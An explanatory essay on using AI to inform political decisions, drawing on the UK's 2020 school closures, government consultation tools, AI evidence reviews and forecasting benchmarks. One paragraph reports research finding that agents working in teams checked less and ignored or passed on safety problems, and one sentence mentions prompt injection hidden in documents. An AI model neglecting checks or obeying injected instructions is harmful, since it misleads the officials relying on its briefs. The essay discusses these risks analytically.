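# Using AI to Inform High-Stakes Political Decisions, and the Risks of Automated Governance

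## What political leaders cannot process and what AI is meant to add

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to read evidence, make forecasts, compare options and draft advice ahead of political decisions. Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?* cites a 2023 report in which 37% of UK government bodies were already using AI, and about as many were piloting it or planning to. The 37% includes any use, however routine. Decisions about wars, epidemics, budgets and treaties are a harder case, because the stakes are high and the people affected cannot opt out.

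In decision support, a system informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to decide. In delegation, the system's output takes effect as the decision, whether or not a human can veto it. Automated governance is government in which systems, rather than officials, make public decisions or settle them in practice. Supporters of AI in government argue that leaders don't have time to read everything they should take into account. Critics worry that nobody will be able to find out why a system gave the advice it did, that what is easy to measure will displace what people value, and that power will pass to those who run the systems.

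### Closing the schools

In March 2020 the governments of the UK had to decide whether to close schools to slow the spread of Covid-19. The day before they decided, the epidemic modellers advising ministers finished a brief of nineteen short points, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on the impact of school closures on COVID-19* (2020). They estimated that closing schools would cut the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, by 10% to 20%. They expected that number to be near one after the restrictions already announced, but did not know whether it would be above or below one.

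That uncertainty mattered a great deal, because an epidemic grows when the reproduction number is above one and shrinks when it is below one. If the number was 1.1, a cut of 10% to 20% would bring it to between 0.99 and 0.88, and the epidemic would shrink. If it was 1.3, the same cut would bring it to between 1.17 and 1.04, and the epidemic would keep growing, but more slowly.

School closures would take three or four weeks to affect intensive care wards and would have to last several months. Some children would go to their grandparents, who were at greater risk from the virus, but the modellers thought it highly likely that the overall health benefit outweighed this risk. They did not think anyone could meaningfully model the alternative of keeping schools open with more distance between pupils.

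The brief drew on three modelling papers, including LSHTM's *The impact of adding school closure to other social distance measures* (2020), and two earlier consensus views. In one of those views, SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on the impact of mass school closures* (2020), the modellers had expected closures to delay the epidemic's peak by at most three weeks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) heard that England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, received a draft review of the research on schools and coronavirus between about 15 and 17 March.

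All of this concerned the spread of the virus and its load on hospitals, but a cabinet also had to weigh lost schooling, parents' work and children's safety at home. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report of the UK's public inquiry, found that none of the four governments had made a detailed impact assessment before closing schools. Most children were at very low risk from the disease, so the closures protected adults at children's expense. They also stopped teachers from seeing children at risk of abuse. In England, incidents of death or serious harm to babies under one were 31% higher between April and September 2020 than in the same months of 2019. Babies do not go to school, so the figure relates to the lockdown as a whole, but Hallett judged that ministers could have foreseen a rise in abuse at home. Whitty told the inquiry that "the choice was usually between two bad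 outcomes with one being worse".

### Why governments attend to so little

The American political scientist and economist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of how people decide under such conditions. A perfectly rational person would list every option, work out all the consequences of each and choose the best. Simon argued that real people have too little time, knowledge and computing ability to do this, so they search only until they find an option that is good enough. He called this bounded rationality. Scotland's decision on schools looks like an example. Tes, in *Covid inquiry*, reports that John Swinney, then deputy first minister, said his government had considered no alternative to complete closure in March 2020 because of the scale of the situation.

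Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that whole governments, with their thousands of officials, behave this way too. Interest groups, agencies, journalists and academics push information at politicians on every subject at once, and the hard part is picking out what matters with limited attention.

Their evidence comes from budgets. In Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, they start from the older theory that governments adjust last year's policy by small steps. Written as a formula, policy this year is *P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ, where *e*ₜ is a random adjustment. Changes of that sort, gathered over many years and programmes, should form a bell curve. So should the changes made by a government that read everything in proportion. Such a government would combine its indicators of the state of the world into a weighted index,

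*L*ₜ = *w*₁*I*₁ + *w*₂*I*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*I*ₖ,

and change policy as the index required. Individual indicators may jump about wildly, but a sum of many of them, with weights that are not too unequal, tends towards a bell curve.

Jones and Baumgartner then plotted the yearly percentage changes in US federal budget categories from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a bell curve, far too many programmes barely changed, too few changed by a moderate amount, and a few grew or shrank drastically. Other researchers have found the same pattern in British, German and Danish budgets. On this account, governments ignore most problems most of the time, then change policy abruptly when one catches their attention. For example, plenty of information had pointed to trouble at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but policymakers treated it as irrelevant until photographs of prisoners being abused appeared.

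The pattern is better established than its cause. A war can outweigh every other indicator and make a budget jump even under a government that attends to everything. In a review of the book, Johnson lists "friction" in institutions alongside bounded rationality as a reason policy moves so rarely, and Jones and Baumgartner's own simulations show that institutional constraints make the lurches more extreme. An AI system that read every report would relieve the shortage of attention, but it would not help with institutional obstacles such as a hostile legislature.

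### Volume, interactions and time

"Too much to process" covers several different troubles, and a tool that cures one may leave the others alone.

The most obvious limit is the volume of information leaders can process, and AI looks best suited to helping with that. But some important information never reaches them. Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, told the UK inquiry that it was hard to get colleagues to attend to domestic violence during lockdown; one explanation was that it was "not showing up in the data". Hallett replies that decision-makers should have looked at other sources, such as calls to helplines, which rose by 120% over 24 hours in early April. An AI that summarised only the data ministers already had would also have missed the problem.

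Stauffer's 2020 talk, *How to guard the guardians themselves*, makes the related point that giving policymakers more information, even accurate information, does not necessarily lead to better decisions, and that they need help selecting and using it. Stauffer's review of 111 studies favoured structured methods for scoring options against several criteria, along with simulation games, over "nudges" and more diverse teams. This ranking is tentative because, by Stauffer's own account, most of the studies were of low to mediocre quality.

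Interactions between the parts of a problem are harder to handle. Grisogono (2020) explains in *How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* that nobody can solve an interdependent problem one part at a time, because the partial solutions interfere with one another. The article draws on years of experiments in which people tried to run small simulated worlds on a computer. Most had some early successes, but then the side effects of their decisions created new problems, their repairs caused further damage, and about 90% drove their worlds into catastrophic or chronic failure. The experimenters had set the difficulty at the edge of human competence, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of how often real cabinets fail. It is more informative that the people who failed jumped to a conclusion early and then defended it against the evidence.

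British ministers ran into this limit in 2020. The Treasury could model how school closures would affect parents' ability to work, but it did not estimate how many jobs or how much output would be lost with a lockdown or without one. Nobody built a model that covered both the epidemic and the economy. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, thought such a model unworkable, partly because no one could predict how people would behave. Other witnesses thought it possible, and Hallett concluded that governments should try to develop one.

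Time seems the simplest of the three. The Covid inquiry heard that one day of planning went into closing schools (BBC, *One day of planning went into Covid school closures, inquiry hears*). Swinney said that Scotland "did not have the time or the opportunity" to assess the effects of the closures. But a Northern Irish official, Karen Pearson, told the inquiry that her office "should have found a way to make time", and there are reasons to agree with her. The modellers had given a view on school closures as early as 10 February. Ministers also had some time, but they used it on other decisions. The New Statesman (2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that the question of locking down London "was considered more carefully and at greater length" than the decision on schools.

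None of this means they should have waited. The UK Government's response to the inquiry's report lists among the faults a failure to respond quickly enough and a failure to take the effects on children seriously. Faster analysis would help with both if somebody asked for it.

### Language models, agents and the steps of a decision

Much of the present interest in AI advisers comes from language models. Developers train such a model on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train it further to follow instructions. It can summarise a report, estimate the chance of an event, draft advice or play the part of a foreign minister. It can also produce false statements as fluently as true ones. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs calculations. In simulation research, "agent" also means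 a simulated person or organisation.

In the most ambitious version of the idea, AI takes part in every stage of a decision. Systems gather and condense the evidence, although the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and never reaches a central authority. They forecast the results of each option, then simulate many options side by side, including how the people affected would react. The options then go through ethical validation, a check against stated moral, legal or political standards. A government would test the AI before relying on it, for instance in imaginary crises. The final steps are making the decision and answering for the result.

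How much the system settles depends on the role that a government gives it. Here are four possible roles, applied to the schools.

| Role | What the system would do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Summarises the modelling, the helpline figures and the economic data | Ministers |
| Recommends | Compares full closure, partial closure and delay, and advises one of them | Ministers |
| Decides subject to a veto | Orders closure unless ministers stop it before a deadline | The system, unless ministers act |
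| Decides alone | Orders closure, and no one can overrule it | The system |

Informing and recommending are decision support; the last two roles are delegation. The boundaries between these roles are not firm. A summary influences its reader by what it leaves out, and a recommendation that arrives ten minutes before a press conference may in effect be a decision. The United Arab Emirates has announced an AI system as an advisory member of its cabinet, which is formally decision support. Some voters favour delegation. Pérez-Ortiz cites a 2020 survey in which 51% of Europeans favoured giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm.

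Grisogono offers three reasons to keep a human involved in the decision. People will trust a system only after working with it for some time, experienced officials know things that aren't in any database, and people may not want to be shut out of running their own societies. The first two reasons could weaken as systems improve and absorb what officials know, but the third doesn't depend on how good the system is.

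### An adviser for heads of state

On 12 December, Boston Global Forum's *BGF Introduces “Boston Areti AI (BAI)” to Assist Heads of State* (2025) announced a "constitutional-grade AI advisory system" that would work around the clock and is meant to help with nearly everything described so far. Michael Dukakis, a former governor of Massachusetts, co-founded the forum, which is a policy group. The system would give leaders daily briefings, policy options backed by evidence, and simulated scenarios reaching six months, two years and ten years ahead. It would review every major recommendation for its effect on human dignity, peace, social stability, justice, fairness and cultural respect. It would also monitor the leader for signs of fatigue, stress or anger, and suggest a pause before an irreversible step. Each country would have a separate version.

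This proposal comes from the system's promoters. The announcement reports no trial or measure of accuracy, and it does not explain how the system would detect anger or score dignity. It is useful here because it shows what people hope for. The briefings are meant to help leaders with the volume of information, the scenarios with interactions, and the constant availability with lack of time, though a prompt to slow down would take more time.

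The promoters describe the system as an adviser, "never as an authority", which places it in the first two rows of the table. But an adviser that chooses the options, judges their ethics and tells a president when he is too upset to act would still have a great deal of influence. The ethical review is also difficult because peace and justice can conflict, as they do when a treaty grants an amnesty to war criminals. The system could not rank such options until somebody had decided how much each value counts. Pérez-Ortiz argues more generally that social, political and ethical considerations are hard to turn into a formula for a machine to optimise. That article also rates machine reasoning as weak, which is out of date, but better reasoning does not remove the difficulty with values.

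### What better information would leave undecided

Suppose the cabinet had had a perfect version of such an adviser in March 2020. Ministers would have had accurate figures for the reproduction number, the deaths that closing schools would prevent, the schooling children would lose and the number of children who would come to harm at home. They might well have chosen differently, perhaps with more protection for children at risk, but they would still have had to decide how much harm to children was acceptable to save older people's lives. The Week's *Was shutting schools during Covid a mistake?* reports that Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, later said the prime minister "chose the NHS over children". His wording is loaded, but it describes a choice between people's interests, and a better forecast would only have made clearer what each option involved.

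A closing submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) insists that the government's scientists give advice and that balancing competing considerations is the job of elected politicians. This argument rests on the politicians' right to decide, so it would hold even if the scientists were better judges.

An assessment of any AI system offered to a government should therefore establish which of the three limits (volume, interactions or time) the system removes, and which parts of the decision are not information problems.

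## Gathering and condensing the evidence

Governments often fail to use evidence that already exists. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) gives an example from 2022, when the Ministry of Justice ordered prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". There were sixty years of research on how labels affect offenders. Gilbert, a former head of data science at 10 Downing Street, could find no clean study showing that the word "resident" reduces reoffending, but thinks the people who gave the order had probably read none of the research. An AI system could find that research in minutes and condense it to two pages, though making the summary reliable is harder.

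### From 8,000 documents to one brief

Suppose a cabinet is considering closing schools, and 8,000 documents may be relevant. The system first searches databases and the government's own files, a step called retrieval. A keyword search finds documents that use the same words as the question. Most systems also convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. That way a search for "school closures" also finds a paper on shutting classrooms. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the department's prototype, which searches the open research catalogue OpenAlex, suggests themes, and returns a table of papers with links.

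Next, the model extracts data from each document into fixed fields, such as the estimate, its uncertainty, the country and the date. From the modellers' brief of March 2020, it should extract both the estimated effect of closing schools and the uncertainty about the reproduction number.

A model can handle only so much text at once, so the system then writes summaries of summaries. In batches of twenty, 8,000 documents become 400 summaries, then 20, then one brief. Newer models accept longer texts and need fewer layers. Many systems also assign subjects such as epidemiology, the economy and child welfare to separate agents, and a coordinating agent merges their reports. Dividing the work saves time but adds another layer of summary.

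Finally, the system links each sentence of the brief to the passage it is based on. Readers can use these links to catch unsupported claims, but not to find what the brief left out.

### How a decisive point gets lost

Say that one document contains a point that ought to settle the decision, and that each summary keeps it with probability 0.95. After three layers the probability that it survives is

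0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857,

so about one time in seven the leader never sees it. If the decision depends on ten such points, the chance that all ten arrive is 0.857¹⁰, or about one in five.

The 0.95 is only an illustration, and the multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. When one model writes all three layers, a point it kept once will probably survive again, which would raise the combined survival rate. But the first summary may drop the context that made the point look important, which would lower the rate. Civil servants also lose information as a paper moves up through a ministry, so a fair test would measure their losses too.

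The modellers' uncertainty about the reproduction number is easily lost when the evidence is condensed. "Closing schools would cut the reproduction number by 10% to 20%" is an accurate summary, but a minister who read only that would not know that the epidemic might keep growing even with schools closed.

Omissions can't be seen in the final brief, so a check has to start from the sources. Someone who has not seen the brief reads a sample of the original documents and writes down the points that matter. A colleague then looks for each point in every layer of summaries. If the system loses one point in seven, a check of 20 points has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.857²⁰) of finding at least one missing. A check of 100 points would find about 14 missing and show the layer at which each was lost. Most documents contain nothing decisive, so the sample should include some that experts consider important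 and some drawn at random.

### Consult

The UK government holds around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its in-house AI team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult finds common themes in the responses to each question, and officials edit and approve the list of themes. A language model then tags every response with the themes it contains, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

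The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people checked the tags on 87,738 responses. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's tags that the reviewer accepts) with recall (the share of the reviewer's tags that the tool found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If Consult tags a response with themes A and B and the reviewer tags it with A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is two thirds and F1 is 0.8. Consult's F1 averaged 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers averaged 0.710 when compared with each other. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

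The comparison is weaker than it looks because reviewers saw Consult's tags already filled in and changed the ones they disagreed with, spending a median of 19 seconds on each response. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with a system's answer even against other evidence, would raise Consult's score. Starting from the same tags would also raise it, because two people who separately edit the same draft will usually end up closer to the draft than to each other, whether or not the draft was good. For example, if Consult tags a response with A, one reviewer adds B and another adds C, each reviewer scores 0.67 against Consult but only 0.5 against the other reviewer.

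The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compared the department's own tool with analysts who identified themes separately, and with people who started from the tool's list and corrected it. The tool found about 75% of the themes in the first test and 90% in the second, and its F1 scores for tagging were 0.75 and 0.93. The two tests used different consultations, so people's anchoring on the tool's answers may not explain the whole gap.

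| Test | Tool against people (F1) | People against each other (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | – |
| Consult, water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, people working separately | 0.75 | – |
| Transport tool, people correcting the tool | 0.93 | – |

The Scottish figure comes from the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) and the water figures from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The latter also reports that Consult's results matched those of one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups matched each other 55% of the time. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

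Even so, 0.75 is a respectable score for a task on which people differ so much. Where the Department for Transport could compare analysts with one another, its tool generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. The savings are also large. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses on the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

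Errors in individual tags matter less if they barely change the overall results. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' changes moved each common theme by an average of half a place in the rankings. But that calculation left out themes found in under 5% of responses, and these can still be important, since one midwife or prison officer may point out a flaw that nobody else has noticed. The Department for Transport's tool looks for rare themes separately for this reason. Reviewers of the benefits consultation added almost three times as many tags as they removed, so by their standards Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly applied them.

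Responses from an organised campaign were harder. In the first round, Consult scored 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer for each response, it scored 0.86. Experts may have improved the list of themes between rounds, or the second set of reviewers may have been more willing to accept what they saw.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, held group discussions about Consult with 144 members of the public. Most were comfortable with it because it does a small part of the work, under human oversight, and makes no decisions. According to the UK government's *Consult* (2026), departments are on a waiting list and full rollout should come in 2027. Even a good sorting tool can't correct for who chose to respond. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) found that a similar method recovered many of the themes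 in analysts' own reports on public opinion, but raised doubts about how well the data represented the public.

### Reviews of research

Sorting opinions is easier than establishing what is true. In early 2024, two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, separately reviewed the evidence on how new technology affects growth, one with AI tools and one without. Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (2025) that the AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the other took 117.75. With AI, analysing the papers took 15 hours instead of 34, but revisions took 27 hours instead of 18.25 because the first draft was worse.

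The finished reviews were similar in quality but had only four of 38 studies in common, even though the researchers had the same instructions and both lists looked credible. Only one researcher worked on each review, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the tools. Whatever the cause, what a minister reads depends heavily on how studies are retrieved, and someone who read only one review would have no sign that the search could have produced such a different list.

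*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger pilot at a research service for the UK Foreign Office, where researchers tried three tools on 19 products between October 2024 and April 2025. On speed, 44% of their comments were positive and 6% negative. On quality, 22% were positive, 28% negative and the rest mixed. They found the tools most useful for getting to know a topic and less useful for judging sources or for writing. The results are ten people's impressions rather than measurements, and the tools are now old.

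More recent tests evaluate each step separately. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) found that models helped most with screening papers and were weaker at extracting structured data from them. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the findings of recent Cochrane reviews, the standard summaries of medical evidence. The agents were built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. They failed mostly when they did not find the relevant review. When they found it, they reported it well but tended to word its conclusions too strongly.

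For a leader, an overstated finding may be worse than a missing one. A summary could cite the same paper for "closures may slow the epidemic" or "closures slow the epidemic", and a reader would have to open the paper to learn which wording it supports.

Many of these tests use a second AI model to mark the answers. *Learning from AVA* (2026) compared AVA, a research assistant that applies strict evidence thresholds, with the commercial system Perplexity on 300 World Bank documents. One judge model gave AVA an average of 8.35 and Perplexity 7.77. Another gave them nearly equal averages, 8.81 and 8.77. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, a disagreement among judge models over a single penalty changed which agents the benchmark could rank.

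### The Romanian Senate test

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested models on work closer to a politician's. It used 15 Romanian law proposals, each with an official memorandum explaining why it is needed. Six models each wrote five justifications for every proposal, working from its text. A judge model then scored the 450 answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the official version.

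GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 all averaged about 4.6, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. The models did best on laws that put European Union directives into effect or changed procedures, which follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on proposals with a local political history, such as one earmarking money for a particular religious institution. For those proposals, they wrote plausible reasons drawn from general templates.

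Haiku usually named the right kinds of argument, but filled them in with less accurate details, including invented article numbers and wrong dates. Lucau and Voicu call this a "competence trap", because a busy legislator sees the correct structure and vocabulary and stops checking. They also argue that failures compound. The politician lacks time to verify, the model lacks local knowledge, and the judge model may lack the same knowledge and so miss the error. (They build this on Simon's bounded rationality.)

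The test has several weaknesses. Fifteen laws is a small sample, and the judge never gave a score below 3 and tended to score longer answers higher. Stronger models have appeared since. The memoranda are also an odd standard of truth, because a government writes them to persuade. A model that matches one perfectly has reproduced the official reason for a law, which may not be the real one. Its output is therefore much more useful for drafting than as evidence of why somebody wants the law passed.

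### Invention, shared errors and forgery

Language models were once most notorious for inventing sources. Avis and colleagues cite Haman and Školník, who found in 2023 that two thirds of the papers ChatGPT listed for a literature review did not exist, and advised against using it. Two years later they repeated the experiment with a version that searches the web, found that it identified real and influential papers, and reversed their advice. Links to sources make a wholly invented paper easy to catch, but errors about a real paper, such as a wrong date or an exaggerated finding, take longer to find.

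Errors are harder still to notice when many offices share them. The system described earlier loses a decisive point one time in seven. If two ministries use unrelated systems with that error rate, both will miss the point only about one time in fifty (0.143 × 0.143 = 0.02). Otherwise, at least one minister will have the point and can raise it in cabinet. If both ministries use the same model on the same documents, they may both miss it as often as one time in seven. The cabinet would then hear the same incomplete account from both ministries and mistake it for independent agreement.

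Adding more agents doesn't reliably fix this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists also see in human groups. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having the coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. If agents in an evidence system behaved the same way, the one writing the summary would assume that the one retrieving the sources had checked them. A government should therefore explicitly assign that check to one agent and have a person test whether it happens.

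Some false documents are created deliberately. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations (The Record, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know who was behind it, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles under their names.

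If a forged leak appears on a research centre's website, newspapers write about it, and a ministry denies it, a retrieval system may find dozens of documents that mention the claim. If the system treats each as separate support, the claim will look well established in a brief, and checking that the brief's links work won't expose the forgery. Systems can defend against this by tracing each claim to its origin and counting origins instead of mentions. Someone still has to judge whether an obscure research centre is real, and an embassy may be better placed to do so than any model. An attacker can also hide instructions to the model in a document's text, which security researchers call prompt injection.

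### The CRAFT principles and the cost of checking

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) divides policymaking into four tasks: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting policies. It proposes five principles for using language models in all four.

| Principle | What policymakers should do | Risk |
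|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose the model and data deliberately, and keep the ability to work without it | Loss of skills, dependence on suppliers |
| Rigour | Treat output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources and with experts | Plausible errors |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision to which the model contributed | Blaming the model |
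| Fairness | Look for people and views that the model under-represents, and bring in other sources | Bias in the training data |
| Transparency | State where and how they used the model, in more detail when it affected the substance | Loss of legitimacy |

The principles are sensible, but they leave open how much checking is enough. Taken literally, rigour would require officials to read all 8,000 documents, which would make the system unnecessary. Spot checks are a compromise. The Department for Transport has a method for estimating how many responses its staff must read to be about 95% confident that they have missed no main theme. In the simplest version of this calculation, someone who reads 59 responses at random has a 95% chance of finding a theme that appears in 5% of all responses. For a theme that appears in 1%, they would need to read about 300.

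Checking can easily become the slowest part of the work. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. The same thing happened on a small scale in the Behavioural Insights Team's review, where analysis got faster and revision got slower, and with Consult, whose two hours of sorting required 22 hours of expert attention. If a ministry buys a system that produces ten times as many briefs but keeps the same number of people to check them, those people will have a tenth as much time for each brief.

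### What nobody wrote down

All these systems work on documents and data. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that much of what matters never takes that form. Writing against central economic planning, he held that the relevant facts exist only as scattered pieces in the minds of millions of people, so no single authority could collect them all and compute the best use of resources. He had in mind "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics cannot include such knowledge, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in the ways that count. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later used the word "tacit" for a related kind of knowledge, which people use skilfully but cannot put into words.

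Hayek's solution was to let people on the spot decide, with prices to coordinate them. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and buyers use less of it without needing to know why. People on the spot can also decide whether to close schools, but there is no such price to coordinate their decisions.

In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange, who had defended planning in the 1930s, replied to Hayek that an electronic computer could solve the planners' equations in seconds. This addressed the calculation but not the problem of collecting the knowledge. The modern reply is stronger because it addresses the collection. Phones, card payments, satellites and sewer sensors now record local circumstances as they change, and language models can use free text that statisticians had to discard or reduce to categories. When Consult tags 50,000 comments on the water industry and keeps each original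 a click away, it preserves much of the detail that Hayek thought a central office must lose.

Defenders of Hayek can answer that some knowledge does not exist until a person has to act. A head teacher may not know which families could cope with a school closure until she has to plan one. Records also stop being neutral once people know the records will affect them. If funding depends on reported need, reported need will rise. Better sensors don't help with either problem, but a government can reduce both by asking people early and leaving them some discretion.

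Collecting local knowledge also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Gilbert describes a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales, which the government began in 2014 without a pilot and despite objections from probation staff. The government paid companies by results, but reoffending data took two years to arrive and could not show which company deserved the credit. The staff knew about these problems and said so. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million.

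The decision to close schools shows another limit of the modern reply. The closures cut teachers off from children at risk, so an AI system that relied on teachers' reports would have received fewer of them just as the danger grew. Unless someone had warned the system about this, it could have misread the drop in reports as a drop in danger.

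## Forecasting what each option would lead to

Ministers who have read the evidence still need to know what each option would probably lead to. Advisers often answer with phrases such as "a distinct possibility". The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied political forecasting since the 1980s, says such phrases can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (reported in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, 2026). They also protect the adviser, because nobody can later show that the forecast was wrong.

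### Questions with a date and a test

A forecasting question needs an answer that people can agree on afterwards. "Will the fighting between Cambodia and Thailand get worse?" is too vague, but RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* includes a version that someone can check: whether the conflict would result in at least 20 deaths between 4 November 2025 and 15 January 2026. A question this precise can miss important outcomes, because a conflict with 19 deaths could still draw in other countries. Analysts can reduce the problem by splitting a broad worry into several narrow questions. For the schools decision, they might have asked whether the official estimate of the reproduction number would be below one on 20 April, and how many children social workers would see that month.

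AI systems have had trouble writing forecasting questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, tried using them for this and reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) that they assumed data that did not exist, wrote ambiguous tests and missed the political context.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events that she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For *N* yes-or-no questions it is

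*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²,

where *p*ᵢ is the forecast probability and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and says so expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, she expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

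Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. If one crisis in ten leads to war, someone who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but can't tell a minister which crisis is dangerous. The ability to tell such cases apart is called resolution. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares their scores with the score they would get by always predicting the base rate.

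### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that on average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst. Those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better but appeared in the media less often.

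Later results were more encouraging. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) mentions a geopolitical forecasting tournament for research teams, which the US government funded from 2010. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won with thousands of volunteers. It named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that rank the following year, more than luck alone would produce. Superforecasters thought in probabilities, changed their minds in small steps as news came in, and were even more accurate in teams. AI forecasters are now usually compared with them, a much higher standard than the average expert.

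### AI forecasters in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about standard data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction platforms, including markets where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

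It happened slightly sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), on which constant guesses of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. On 11 August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data.

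The superforecasters' score, however, dates from July 2024, when 39 people made a single round of forecasts covering 57 market questions and 521 data questions. The AI systems answered later questions, and the institute adjusts for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecasters were not at their best because they worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in saying so, but the institute also warns that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

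There is also a problem with the market questions, because forecasters see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did worse than that price, and that none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Without the price, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5, hardly better than guessing. With it they scored 68.1, when simply copying it would have earned about 71. The superforecasters saw prices too, so this doesn't bias the comparison much, but it does make the scores a poor guide to how AI would do on a cabinet's questions, most of which have no market. (The better AI systems can search for information, so they should lose less without a price than the basic models did.)

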